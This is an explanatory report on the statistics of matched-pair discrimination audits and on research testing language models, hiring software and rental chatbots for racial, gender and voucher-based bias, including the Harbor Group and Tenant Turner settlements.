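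The most common mistake is to pool all the conversations as if they were independent. In Zhou and colleagues' data, this made the confidence intervals for performance on new problems about half as wide as they should have been. Averaging the repeats for each prompt, then treating the 50 averages as the data, fixes the problem. Pu and colleagues did this before comparing their results.

An auditor who cares only about the 50 prompts can drop the B term, which in the example would reduce the standard error from 0.042 to 0.032. That might suit a test of whether a bank's chatbot correctly answers a fixed list of questions required by a regulator. Most auditors need B, though, because they want to know how the service treats customers in general.

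Running more prompts does not correct the errors of a bad scorer. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three language models judge the safety of 141 chatbot replies. The choice of judge accounted for 44 percent of the variance in the overall result, and disagreements between judges over particular replies accounted for another 17 percent. Using three judges and three versions of the judging prompt roughly halved the standard error, at nine times the cost. A matched-pair audit is less exposed to this error because a harsh judge marks down the answers to Greg and Jamal alike. But the problem remains if the judge is harsher towards a style of answer that one of them gets more often.

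### When nothing goes wrong

Some audits look for failures that should almost never happen, such as a chatbot encouraging a user's suicidal thoughts. If an auditor holds 300 conversations and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be above zero. If the chatbot fails with probability p each time, the chance of 300 clean conversations is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 1 percent, so the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 percent.

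If every conversation is clean, dividing 3 by the number of conversations gives an approximate upper bound on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review medical evidence, recommends this *rule of three* for samples above 30. An auditor who wants more certainty can use a higher confidence level, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* explains. For 300 clean conversations, moving to 99 percent confidence raises the bound from 1 percent to about 1.5 percent.

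With a bound of 1 percent, a service that holds a million such conversations a year could fail in 10,000 of them without contradicting the audit. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 conversations without a failure. The same medical guide advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before they reported none. In an audit, a scorer who overlooks half the failures can easily record none.

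The rule also assumes that the conversations are independent. If the auditor ran ten scripts 30 times each and the chatbot hardly varied its replies to each script, the evidence is closer to that from ten conversations than from 300. Ten conversations without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26 percent.

Comparing rare failures between two kinds of customer is harder still. Suppose a chatbot fails 1 percent of adults and 2 percent of teenagers. The teenagers face twice the risk, but because the gap is only one percentage point, an auditor would need about 2,300 matched pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The auditor may do better to use scripts that produce more failures, provided they report that the result applies only to those scripts.

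### The quality of the matched profiles

An audit can mislead even with thousands of pairs if all the profiles are of the same quality. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman made this objection to job audits in 1993. The problem can arise even if the two résumés in a pair are identical and employers believe that Black and white applicants are equally able on average.

Suppose an employer interviews applicants who seem likely enough to meet some standard of ability. The résumé shows part of that ability, and the employer has to guess the rest. Suppose the employer also believes that the hidden part varies more among white applicants. If the study uses weak résumés, an applicant can meet the standard only with exceptional hidden ability, which the employer expects more often among white applicants, so they get more interviews. If the résumés are strong, only applicants with very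 poor hidden ability fall short. The employer expects those more often among white applicants too, so Black applicants get more interviews.

An applicant clears the bar with probability Φ((x − c)/σ), where x is the quality shown on the résumé, c is the bar, σ is the spread of the hidden part, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose σ is 1.5 for white applicants and 1 for Black applicants. When the résumé is one unit below the bar, 25 percent of white applicants and 16 percent of Black applicants get an interview. At one unit above, the figures are 75 and 84 percent. The employer applies the same bar to everyone, yet an audit would show discrimination against Black applicants in the first case and in their favour in the second.

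Neumark's *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012) proposed a correction. Let γ be an employer's penalty for being Black, so that a Black applicant's chance becomes Φ((x + γ − c)/σ). An audit at one quality level can't separate γ from a difference in σ. But if the résumés vary in quality, the auditor can measure how much a given qualification, such as an extra year of experience, improves each group's chances. A qualification has less effect when σ, the spread of the hidden part, is larger, so the auditor can use the ratio of the two effects to find the ratio of the two groups' σ values and work out γ.

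Neumark applied this method to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data. Better résumés had helped applicants with white names more than those with Black names, which under the model implies a larger spread for Black applicants. The estimated spread was 15 to 37 percent larger, although none of the differences was statistically significant. After the correction, the estimated penalty rose from about 3 percentage points to between 5 and 9, which suggests that the original study understated discrimination.

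Other studies were less robust to this correction. Neumark and Rich applied it to the ten audits with suitable data in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (2019). The housing results held up, but just over half of the estimates from job audits fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Losing significance is weak evidence that there was no discrimination, because the correction makes estimates much less precise. In the Bertrand and Mullainathan data, it raised the standard error from less than 1 point to about 4.

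The correction also assumes that employers value a given qualification equally in both groups, which may be false. If they discount a Black applicant's degree, that discrimination appears in the model as a larger spread. An auditor who varies several qualifications can partly check this, since a difference in spread should weaken all their effects by the same proportion. Neumark's data passed this check, but the check can't rule out employers who discount every qualification by the same proportion.

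A more recent experiment shows how much the applicant's profile can matter. For *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent 36,880 applications to 9,220 advertisements for new graduates, adding credentials to some applications at random. In jobs that employers can screen with tests and other verifiable criteria, a sales internship narrowed the gap between white men and other applicants by 4.1 points, enough to close it. In jobs that depend more on personal judgement, the same internship did not narrow the gap.

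Researchers also disagree about whether the objection concerns discrimination at all. Neumark argues that the law does not count it as discrimination when employers act on group differences in how much hidden ability varies, and that such decisions matter in an audit mainly because its résumés cover an unnaturally narrow range. The economists Patrick Kline and Christopher Walters define discrimination as any difference in an employer's callback rates for otherwise identical Black and white applicants. By that definition, an audit correctly detects discrimination when an employer prefers white applicants because their hidden ability varies more.

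The objection is much weaker for software when the tester writes the whole input. A model may still have learned different associations for the names Greg and Jamal, so the gap can still change with the quality of the résumé. But the tester can submit résumés at ten quality levels under both names and measure the gap at each level, without Neumark's assumptions about hidden ability. If the software returns a score, the tester can also compare scores directly, which avoids the distortion that a pass mark creates. Neumark notes that the problem is simpler for outcomes such as price quotes, which have no pass mark.

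Neumark's correction then adds little, although it could help when a tool reveals only "pass" or "fail" and the tester can make only a few submissions. The objection and the correction matter again if the software looks up information the tester did not write, such as a credit record, or if a recruiter makes the final choice. The tester must still decide which quality levels count most, which depends on who really applies.

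### Catching a single employer

An audit of a whole market can average over thousands of employers, but a regulator needs to know which ones to investigate. Each employer will tolerate only a few fake applications. In *Audits as Evidence*, Kline and Walters (2019) worked out what so few applications can prove. They treat each employer as a small experiment, estimate from all the experiments together how common discrimination is, and use that estimate to interpret each employer's result.

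Take an employer who receives two applications with white names and two with Black names, and calls back only the two white ones. If the employer ignored race and called back two of the four, there would be a one-in-six chance of picking exactly those two. That alone proves little. But Kline and Walters estimated from Bertrand and Mullainathan's data that at most 56 percent of employers who called back two applicants were not discriminating. They also found that 34 percent of employers who called back two applicants had chosen both white ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that such an employer is not discriminating is at most

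(1/6 × 0.56)/0.34 ≈ 0.27

At least about 72 percent of these employers discriminate. In a later experiment with recent graduates, the figure was at least 85 percent. That may justify an investigation, but it would be a poor basis for a public accusation.

Sending more applications per job helps a great deal. Kline and Walters (2020) estimated in *Reasonable Doubt* that about 17 percent of employers in the later experiment discriminated by race. With ten applications per job, a regulator could identify at least 7 percent of the discriminators while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.2 percent of the other employers. Among 1,000 employers, that means about 12 correct accusations and fewer than two false ones. Keeping false accusations this rare leaves more than 150 discriminators undetected.

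By contrast, their earlier paper found that a regulator who investigated every employer with a p-value below 1 percent would make many more accusations, and most would be false. A low p-value means that an innocent employer would rarely produce such a result, but when most employers are innocent, many of them can still produce one by chance.

Testers can't send each employer hundreds of applications because, as Kline and Walters note, that would probably overwhelm the employer and change how it responds. Kline, Rose and Walters avoided this by testing many vacancies at each large company. An AI service is easier still to test because it can answer hundreds of matched inquiries from fresh accounts. The auditor can therefore measure its behaviour directly and rely much less on what is typical of the market. If the software always gives the same answer to the same input, a single pair can prove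 that the name matters for that input, but not that it matters for most customers.

The auditor still needs each conversation to be independent of the others, which fails if the service links the accounts or detects the test. The older method remains useful when many landlords use the same leasing chatbot with their own settings, because an auditor who can send only ten inquiries to each landlord faces the same limit as Kline and Walters.

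### Many comparisons

Auditors can easily test many things on an AI service, but each added comparison raises the chance of a false positive. An auditor who compares four traits on five outcomes, such as tours, prices and response length, makes 20 comparisons. If the service treats everyone equally and the comparisons are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05.

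The simplest protection, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of comparisons, so each p-value has to be below 0.25 percent. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it can hide real gaps. The result for Greg and Jamal, with a p-value of 1.6 percent, would no longer count as significant.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the gaps that the auditor reports. The auditor ranks the 20 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.25 percent, the second with 0.5 percent, and so on. The auditor then finds the last p-value below its limit and reports that gap and every gap with a smaller p-value. Greg and Jamal's gap would count if it ranked seventh, where the limit is 1.75 percent, but not if it ranked first and no other result met its limit. *Supplement to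 "Reasonable Doubt"* (Kline and Walters, 2021) links the search for discriminating employers to the same problem of multiple comparisons, since each employer adds another one.

A screening audit that will lead to further tests can tolerate some false alarms, so the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure suits it. Before naming a company in public, an auditor should use a stricter rule or replicate the finding with new prompts. Replication is often the better choice with an AI service because running more prompts costs little.

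### Fixing the plan in advance

These corrections work only if the auditor counts every comparison, including those that showed no difference. Outsiders can check the count if the auditor registers a plan before the first test. The plan should state the main outcome, the prompts or how they will be chosen, the number of pairs and repeats, the scoring rules, and which conversations will be excluded.

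An audit plan should say when testing will stop. An auditor who checks the p-value after 50, 100, 150 and 200 pairs, and stops as soon as it falls below 5 percent, has about a 13 percent chance of reporting a gap when none exists. Some statistical methods allow early checks, but the auditor has to choose one before testing starts.

An auditor who uses a language model to score responses has even more room to choose a convenient answer. Messing cites a re-analysis by Baumann and colleagues, who varied the model and prompt used to label texts. A dishonest researcher could have reversed the direction of 68 percent of the statistically significant findings by picking the right combination. Someone who honestly adjusts the scoring prompt until the results look sensible could do something similar by accident.

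A public plan might warn the company, so the auditor can file it with a registry that keeps it private until the audit ends. The auditor can still explore other patterns. If replies to Jamal are shorter, for example, the auditor can report that as a tentative finding and test it on prompts held back for the purpose.

### How large a gap matters?

A large enough audit will detect trivial differences. With 100,000 pairs and the same rate of disagreement as before, a gap of 0.3 points would be statistically significant. A small audit that finds no gap does not show that the chatbot is fair. If 40 pairs show no gap at all, the 95 percent confidence interval still runs from about 13 points in Greg's favour to 13 points in Jamal's.

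It helps to decide in advance what size of gap would matter, then compare the whole confidence interval with it. For the original 200 pairs, the interval runs from about 1.4 to 12.6 points. If the smallest gap that matters is 5 points, the auditor has good evidence that the chatbot favours Greg but can't yet tell whether the gap is that large. To rule out a 5-point gap, the auditor would need at least about 260 pairs, even if the observed gap were zero.

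The meaning of a gap also depends on the two rates being compared. If Greg gets a tour 60 percent of the time and Jamal 53 percent, Jamal has to send about 13 percent more inquiries to get the same number of tours. With the same 7-point gap but rates of 10 and 3 percent, he would have to send more than three times as many. Braun and colleagues report that employers called back Black men 5.1 points less often than white men for management jobs, and they translate this gap into about seven applications from a Black man for every five from a white man.

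## What do résumé audits reveal about AI in hiring?

Researchers have repeatedly found that a language model may rate a résumé differently when only the name changes. The average gaps are mostly small, and their direction varies between studies. When one team compared fourteen models in 2026, the oldest favoured White and male names, while most of the newer ones favoured Black names, female names or both. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that researchers prompted themselves. The few studies of commercial hiring products measured other things, such as how often real applicants of each race passed, and found faults that swapping names would not have revealed.

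### Experiments on early models

Lippens (2024), in *Computer says ‘no’*, took 1,920 vacancies from the public employment service in Flanders and paired each with 18 CVs that differed only in the name. That made 34,560 combinations, all in Dutch. In June 2023 a script sent them one at a time to GPT-3.5, with instructions to score, from 1 to 100, how likely it was to invite the candidate to an interview.

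Candidates with Dutch names scored 67.6 on average. Every other group scored lower, by between 0.96 points (White American names) and 2.42 points (Eastern European names). Since White American names lost points too, some of the penalty probably reflects a mismatch between the name and the language of the CV. Such a mismatch wouldn't explain why Black American names scored 0.88 points below White American ones. Men and women scored about the same overall.

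Scores differed much more between individual names than between groups. Gaetan Bihsinga and Tanguy Mangala, both names for Central African men, scored seven points apart. But some of that spread is chance, because the experiment used 812 full names and each appeared only about 43 times on average.

*Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) describes a simulation of a different step, ranking a large pile of résumés. Wilson and Caliskan used three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, and ranked 554 résumés by how closely their numbers matched those of 571 job descriptions. White names were overrepresented in the top 10 percent of résumés in 85.1 percent of tests, and Black names in 8.6 percent. No test favored Black men's names over white men's.

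The 85.1 percent is a share of tests, not of applicants, so it doesn't show how large the gaps were. To mirror the US population, the researchers also chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black men's names. The models' choices may partly reflect how rare a name was.

Gaebler and colleagues got nearly the opposite result in 2024 with their 801 real applications for teaching jobs. The eight models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones. The researchers then varied the set-up on GPT-3.5 to see whether it explained the pattern. The pattern held when they reworded the prompt, removed the interview transcripts, replaced the diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, or told the model to follow guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity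 Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

An, Huang and colleagues randomly assigned experience, education and skills to about 361,000 fictitious résumés and had five models score them from 0 to 100. They report in *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025) that all five models favoured women and most penalised Black men. GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points above white men, white women 0.22 above and Black men 0.30 below. Comparing all Black candidates with all white ones would have shown a gap of less than 0.1 points, because Black women's advantage and Black men's penalty nearly cancel out.

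Gaps this small can still keep some people from getting interviews. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35 percent of applicants would advance, and the rate for Black men would be 1.4 percentage points lower than the rate for white men.

### The 2026 experiments

Those models are now several generations old. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, tested how 20 more recent models choose between two people. The decisions included promotions, mortgages and university places, but not résumé screening. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the names and stated genders swapped the second time. The models chose the woman 56.4 percent of the time when being chosen was good for the person, and the man 51.3 percent of the time when it was bad, as with a layoff. Ethnicity made almost no difference.

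*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is the closest match to the older audits of employers. It adapts the design that Kline, Rose and Walters used on large US companies. The researchers sampled 6,006 entry-level job postings to match the employers in that audit and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one.

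Each of the fourteen models received one profile at a time, with instructions to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to offering a phone screen. The prompt included the employer's name, job title, location and date, but no job description. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, to zero. A second experiment compared men's and women's names in 48,048 pairs.

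In the table, a plus sign means the model favoured White or male names. A dagger marks gaps that remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. The second column comes from the race experiment.

| Model | Answered yes (%) | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91 | +2.12† | +1.92† |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | −0.35 | −5.80† |
| GPT-4o mini | 48 | −0.61† | −1.85† |
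| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 | −3.01† | −0.84† |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46 | −0.70† | −0.41† |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52 | −0.16 | −0.53† |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40 | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13 | −0.16 | −0.68† |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44 | −1.04† | −2.12† |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58 | −0.40 | no result |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 49 | −1.04† | −0.63† |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 78 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53 | −0.67† | −0.18 |
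| GLM-5.1 | 65 | −1.60† | −0.67† |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, was the only one to favour White names. Its answer was yes for only the White candidate in 953 pairs and for only the Black candidate in 443. Seven of the thirteen later models clearly favoured Black names, and the other six had gaps that were not significant after the correction. OpenAI's models went from favouring White names (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to slightly favouring Black ones (GPT-4o mini) to no significant gap (GPT-5.4 mini).

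GPT-3.5 Turbo approved Black candidates 2.12 percentage points less often than White candidates, about the same as the 2.1-point gap in contact rates that Kline and colleagues found among employers. The two gaps are hard to compare because employers contacted about a quarter of applicants, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo approved 91 percent. At that rate, a Black candidate's chance of approval was only about 2 percent lower than a White candidate's, but the chance of rejection was about a quarter higher.

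US regulators often use the *four-fifths rule*, which flags a selection process when one group passes at less than 80 percent of the rate of the most successful group. None of the racial gaps comes close to that threshold. The largest gender gap was in Claude 3 Haiku, which approved roughly 22 percent of men and 28 percent of women, so the men's rate was just under 80 percent of the women's.

Gao and colleagues think the reversal comes from changes in post-training, when developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from a mass of text. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the teaching study, suggests the same cause, but neither team tested it. Model size may matter too, since Meta's small Llama 3.1 favoured Black names by 3 points, while its much larger Llama 3.3 barely favoured them.

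The evidence for a change between generations is also thin for 2023, because only one model represents that year. It is unclear why GPT-oss-120b approved 13 percent of candidates in the race experiment but 45 percent in the gender experiment, since the researchers describe using the same prompt and postings for both.

### Why the studies disagree

A model's generation can't fully explain the differing results, because four of these studies tested GPT-3.5 and no two found the same pattern. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured White and male names. Lippens found that it scored Black American names below White American ones but treated men and women alike. An and colleagues found that it favoured women and penalised only Black men, while Gaebler and colleagues found that it favoured both women and minorities. OpenAI updated the model during this period, so the teams did not all test the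 same version. They also gave it different tasks, from rating Flemish truck drivers to rating Texan teachers.

The format of the AI's answer can also affect an audit's result. In the Flemish study, GPT-3.5 gave 42 percent of candidates a score of exactly 70 and another 25 percent exactly 50. With scores this bunched, a two-point gap between two groups' averages could mean that one in ten candidates in the lower-scoring group got a 50 instead of a 70. An employer who interviewed everyone above 60 would then reject ten percentage points more of that group, while an employer who also accepted a 50 would interview both groups at the same rate.

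A model that has to choose between two people can't rate them equally, so even a slight preference may decide the outcome. Rozado cites an earlier study in which models rated men's and women's résumés about equally one at a time, but picked the woman more often from a pair. Forced choices are also sensitive to order. In Rozado's favourable scenarios, the models chose the first candidate 57.2 percent of the time, a slightly larger effect than gender had. If the man had always come first, the two effects would have roughly cancelled out, and the models would have looked fair.

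Prompt wording seems to matter less, at least in the cases researchers have checked. Gaebler and colleagues saw only modest changes when they reworded the prompt, though they tried this on only one model. When Rozado deleted the line stating each person's gender, leaving only the names to indicate it, the share of women chosen fell from 56.4 to 54.1 percent. Gao and colleagues used the same prompt for all fourteen models, so the models can be compared with each other, but a different prompt might have produced a different ranking.

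Most audits compare one name with another, which hides any effect that all names share. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added a résumé with no name. One Gemini model gave an underqualified candidate a lower score when the résumé had a male, female, Black, Hispanic or White name than when it had no name.

Different measures can give conflicting results even on the same résumés. Yashwant and colleagues ran an illustrative test with 100 invented candidates and nine added traits, such as age or a disability. Scores and shortlists hardly changed, but measures of how far candidates moved in the ranking produced borderline warnings. One warning was for the neutral résumés, which had no added trait, so that measure may partly reflect noise.

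AI models that screen job applications may also prefer some models' writing to others'. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 pairings of a candidate with a job, and nine models scored the letters from 1 to 10. When the scoring models saw only the letter, they rated the highest-scoring writer, Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.45 points above average and the lowest-scoring, a small Llama model, 0.53 below. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage shrank to 0.12 points. In the worst combination of writers, about two of every 25 strong candidates lost their place to a weaker one because of which model had written their letter.

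Models' preference for their own writing may be stronger for résumés. Pagan and colleagues cite work by Xu and colleagues in which models preferred résumés they had written to human-written ones 67 to 82 percent of the time. This should do little harm in a matched-pair audit if both candidates have the same text. But if a model writes the two versions separately, it can create a false gap between the candidates, since one version may end up closer to the style that the scoring model rates higher. Yashwant and colleagues therefore recommend writing and scoring the résumés with models from different families.

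### From a prompted model to a hiring product

Wilson and Caliskan argue that tests of openly available models can approximate what commercial hiring systems do, which outsiders can rarely examine. But many products do more than send a résumé to a model. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes tools that extract information from résumés, match it to jobs, predict personality, score games and analyse video interviews. A product may combine tools from different companies. If one tool removes the name before another scores the résumé, a bias that researchers found by prompting the second tool alone may never affect an applicant.

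Removing names doesn't guarantee equal results. When Gaebler and colleagues stripped names, pronouns and colleges from the teaching applications, the groups' pass rates hardly changed, and software could still predict race and gender quite accurately from the remaining text. A product that strips names before scoring would pass any audit that only swaps names, even if its results were unequal.

The best evidence on a product in real use comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study. It uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the applicants had played online games made by pymetrics, whose software used the results to recommend applicants or not. Pymetrics supplied the data but could not edit or veto the research.

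Across all jobs, the software recommended 58.3 percent of White applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. The researchers also tested each position separately. They counted a position as having *adverse impact* if the ratio fell below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant, with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for testing many positions. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6 percent had adverse impact against them. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

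Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) explains how both results can be true, using the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each job. The tool recommends 70 Black and 50 White applicants for the warehouse job, and 30 Black and 50 White applicants for the finance job. Overall, it recommends half of each group, so the ratio of the Black recommendation rate to the White rate is 1. For the finance job alone, the ratio is 0.6.

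New York City requires employers to commission bias audits of automated hiring tools and, in its guidance, appears to tell auditors to merge data from all of a vendor's clients. Bommasani and colleagues think auditors should measure each position separately, the approach already used in US employment guidelines.

Résumé audits can hide differences in the same way. GPT-oss-120b had almost no racial gap in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, but it gave the two candidates different answers in about 2,800 pairs, favouring the White name almost as often as the Black name. In about three-fifths of the pairs where at least one candidate got a yes, the other got a no. The model might favour White names for some jobs and Black names for others, or its answers might be unstable. Running each profile twice under the same name would help distinguish these explanations.

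The pymetrics study shows that a tool can recommend far fewer applicants from one group even when it isn't given their names. Its games contain no names, so a résumé audit would have had nothing to swap. The results don't show that the software treated anyone differently because of race, since the study compares different people who played differently and had no independent measure of how good they would have been at the job. About 60 percent of applicants didn't state their race. The records end in 2022, and software that scores games may behave differently from a language model that reads résumés.

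The researchers also found that the same people tended to be rejected repeatedly. Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation, more than would be expected if each decision had been independent. In the same analysis of the fictitious applicants from Kline and colleagues' audit, the rejections looked independent. One reason for the difference is that pymetrics stored each person's results for 330 days and reused them. A covert tester who applied to ten of its clients under one identity would therefore have been repeating much the same test.

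### Outsiders' tests of live products

Outsiders have mostly tested hiring products by posing as paying customers or becoming them. In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) spent about $3,000 on subscriptions to Humantic AI and Crystal, which predict a candidate's personality from a résumé or a LinkedIn profile. They then submitted real people's materials in different forms to test for stability, meaning that irrelevant changes should not alter the result. They did not test for discrimination.

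Neither product passed the audit, which required a correlation of at least 0.90 between two sets of scores, a common minimum for tests that affect individuals. Crystal's scores for dominance correlated at only 0.82 between a PDF and a plain-text version of the same résumé. In two cases a person's score for "steadiness" was around 30 with plain text and around 60 with the PDF, and in two others the reverse was true. Crystal's correlations between a résumé and the same person's LinkedIn profile ranged from 0.23 to 0.53.

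If a résumé contained an e-mail address and a LinkedIn link, Humantic AI permanently connected the two and afterwards gave the same personality score to any document with that e-mail address, even if the document was otherwise blank. In a matched-pair audit, two résumés with different names but the same e-mail address could therefore get identical scores, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the name made no difference. The company noticed the audit within a week and offered to collaborate, but the researchers declined so that they could stay independent.

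The journalist Hilke Schellmann tested two products that interview candidates automatically. According to Gizmodo, *MIT Technology Review* posted a fake job for an office administrator on both, and Schellmann applied. In an ordinary interview with one of them, Curious Thing, she scored 8.5 out of 9 for English. She then answered the questions by reading a German Wikipedia article aloud and scored 6 out of 9.

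The other product, MyInterview, transcribed the German as nonsense English and rated her a 73 percent match for the job. According to *danke for the interview*, a company spokesperson said the software had judged her personality from her voice, not from what she said. In *Hilke Schellmann exposes the flaws in AI*, an interview with Welcome to the Jungle, Schellmann concedes that her tests weren't comprehensive. They used only one speaker, so they can't show how common the failures are.

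Posing as an employer lets the tester see the score, but the fake employer's settings may differ from a real one's. Some products are almost impossible to test this way. Pymetrics, for example, built each model from the game results of at least 50 people who already did the job, so a fake employer would have needed 50 staff.

### What a rejected applicant can find out

A covert applicant usually sees only the employer's reply. The same rejection e-mail could follow a low score from software, a recruiter's decision or a cancelled vacancy. Rhea and colleagues report that employers typically don't tell applicants when software screens them. A rejection sent a few minutes after midnight suggests automation, but an employer can just as easily schedule automatic rejections for office hours.

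Even an applicant who knows that an employer uses screening software can't tell how much the software affected the decision. The vendor pymetrics sorted applicants into two categories for some clients and five for others, and the employer made the final choice. Because each position drew about 2,400 applications on average, Bommasani and colleagues assume that employers rejected nearly everyone the software didn't recommend. They could not check this assumption, even with the vendor's records.

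Laws that require notice help only a little. Wilson and Caliskan reported in April 2025 that Maryland, Illinois, Colorado and New York City required employers to get an applicant's consent before using AI to analyse application or interview materials. But New York City's law exempts firms that use AI alongside human decision-makers, and the firms decide for themselves whether they qualify. Gaebler and colleagues report that only 19 audits appeared in the law's first six months. Applicants who receive a notice learn that software played a part, but they still don't know whether it caused the rejection.

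Covert applications are therefore best at measuring an employer's whole hiring process, whether a person or software made the decision. Investigators can look for shared software indirectly by sending the same fictitious applicants to many employers. If an unusual number of them are rejected by every employer, the employers may be using the same software. To identify which part of the process is at fault, investigators generally need records from the vendor or the employer, which a court may be able to compel. In June 2026, as Gao and colleagues note, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

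## What has covert testing of AI rental services achieved?

Covert testing has led to settlements with companies whose rental software, according to fair housing groups, automatically turned away people with housing vouchers. Harbor Group, a large American landlord, and PERQ, which supplied its leasing chatbot, settled in January 2024. Tenant Turner, whose software lets renters book their own viewings, settled in July 2026. None of them admitted wrongdoing, and no court decided whether the refusals were illegal.

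A housing voucher is a federal subsidy for low-income renters. The tenant pays about 30 percent of household income towards the rent, and the local housing authority pays the landlord the rest. Many states and cities forbid landlords to reject vouchers. The federal Fair Housing Act does not mention vouchers, but it forbids racial discrimination, so both cases relied on the argument that a rule against vouchers mainly excludes Black renters.

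### Harbor Group's leasing chatbot

Liz Richardson, a Black woman with a housing voucher, wanted to rent an apartment in Wheeling, near Chicago, in a complex managed by Harbor. An AI leasing agent on Harbor's website told her it would not accept her housing assistance. She complained to Open Communities, a local fair housing group, which spent more than six months checking whether other renters would get the same answer.

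Open Communities (2024) describes an investigation of AI refusals at over 100 properties, but WBEZ's *Lawsuit alleges AI was used to discriminate against renters using housing vouchers* mentions over 100 automated refusals, which could have come from fewer buildings. Either way, the group had far more evidence than Richardson's single conversation.

In September 2023, Richardson and the group sued Harbor, PERQ and several related companies in federal court. They alleged that the companies "intentionally employed" PERQ's software to communicate a blanket policy against vouchers, according to The Daily Northwestern's *Open Communities lawsuit alleges racial, income-based housing discrimination* (2023). The racial discrimination claim concerned the policy's effect on Black renters, not an intent to reject them. According to Open Communities' *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI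 Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023), 78 percent of voucher holders in Illinois and 85 percent in the Chicago area are Black.

The parties settled four months later through a consent decree, an agreement that a court approves and can enforce. Harbor agreed not to deny housing to voucher applicants solely because of their source of income. It also agreed to two years of monitoring, during which it would report to Open Communities on voucher applications and denials in eight states. Those records cover the final decisions on applications, which testers can't observe by testing the chatbot.

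Evanston Now reports that PERQ agreed not to provide any client, not just Harbor, with automated leasing assistance that violates the Fair Housing Act by automatically denying housing to voucher applicants. This could protect renters whose landlords nobody had tested. But the Act doesn't mention vouchers, so PERQ could dispute whether a particular refusal violates it.

Open Communities also agreed to help the companies write better chatbot answers about vouchers and to provide fair housing training. The companies said they had settled "solely to avoid the cost of additional litigation". Any payment remained confidential, and Richardson had by then found somewhere else to live.

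### Tenant Turner's self-scheduled tours

Tenant Turner's product works more like an online form than a chatbot. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Housing Discrimination Complaint* (2024), landlords picked screening questions from a list, and the software scored each renter's answers from 1 to 10. Renters who scored at least 6 could book a viewing. Landlords could also choose whether they wanted inquiries from people with government vouchers.

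The alliance, a national coalition of fair housing groups, began testing in 2019 with one matched pair. Two fictitious renters requested a viewing of the same home in Washington, D.C., where local law protects voucher holders. The renter with a voucher reached a screen that began with "Sorry" and listed vouchers among the restrictions. The other learned that the request had gone to the property manager.

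In April 2022, Tenant Turner settled a similar case brought by the Massachusetts attorney general and agreed to stop filtering out voucher holders in that state. The alliance and two Pennsylvania groups alleged that it kept doing so elsewhere. Starting in late 2021, they carried out more than 50 *test parts* (one tester's contact with a provider) on homes in a dozen cities and towns. In 45 of these, a tester with a voucher tried and failed to book a viewing. In 44, the tester saw the "Sorry" screen, and in the other, a message that no viewings were available.

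On December 21, 2021, for example, a tester with a voucher failed to book a viewing of a house in Charlotte, North Carolina. The same day, a tester with income from a job asked about the same house and received an e-mail inviting him to schedule a viewing.

The groups deliberately tested Tenant Turner on homes whose listings already excluded vouchers. The tests therefore showed that the software enforced the exclusion, but not how common such exclusions were.

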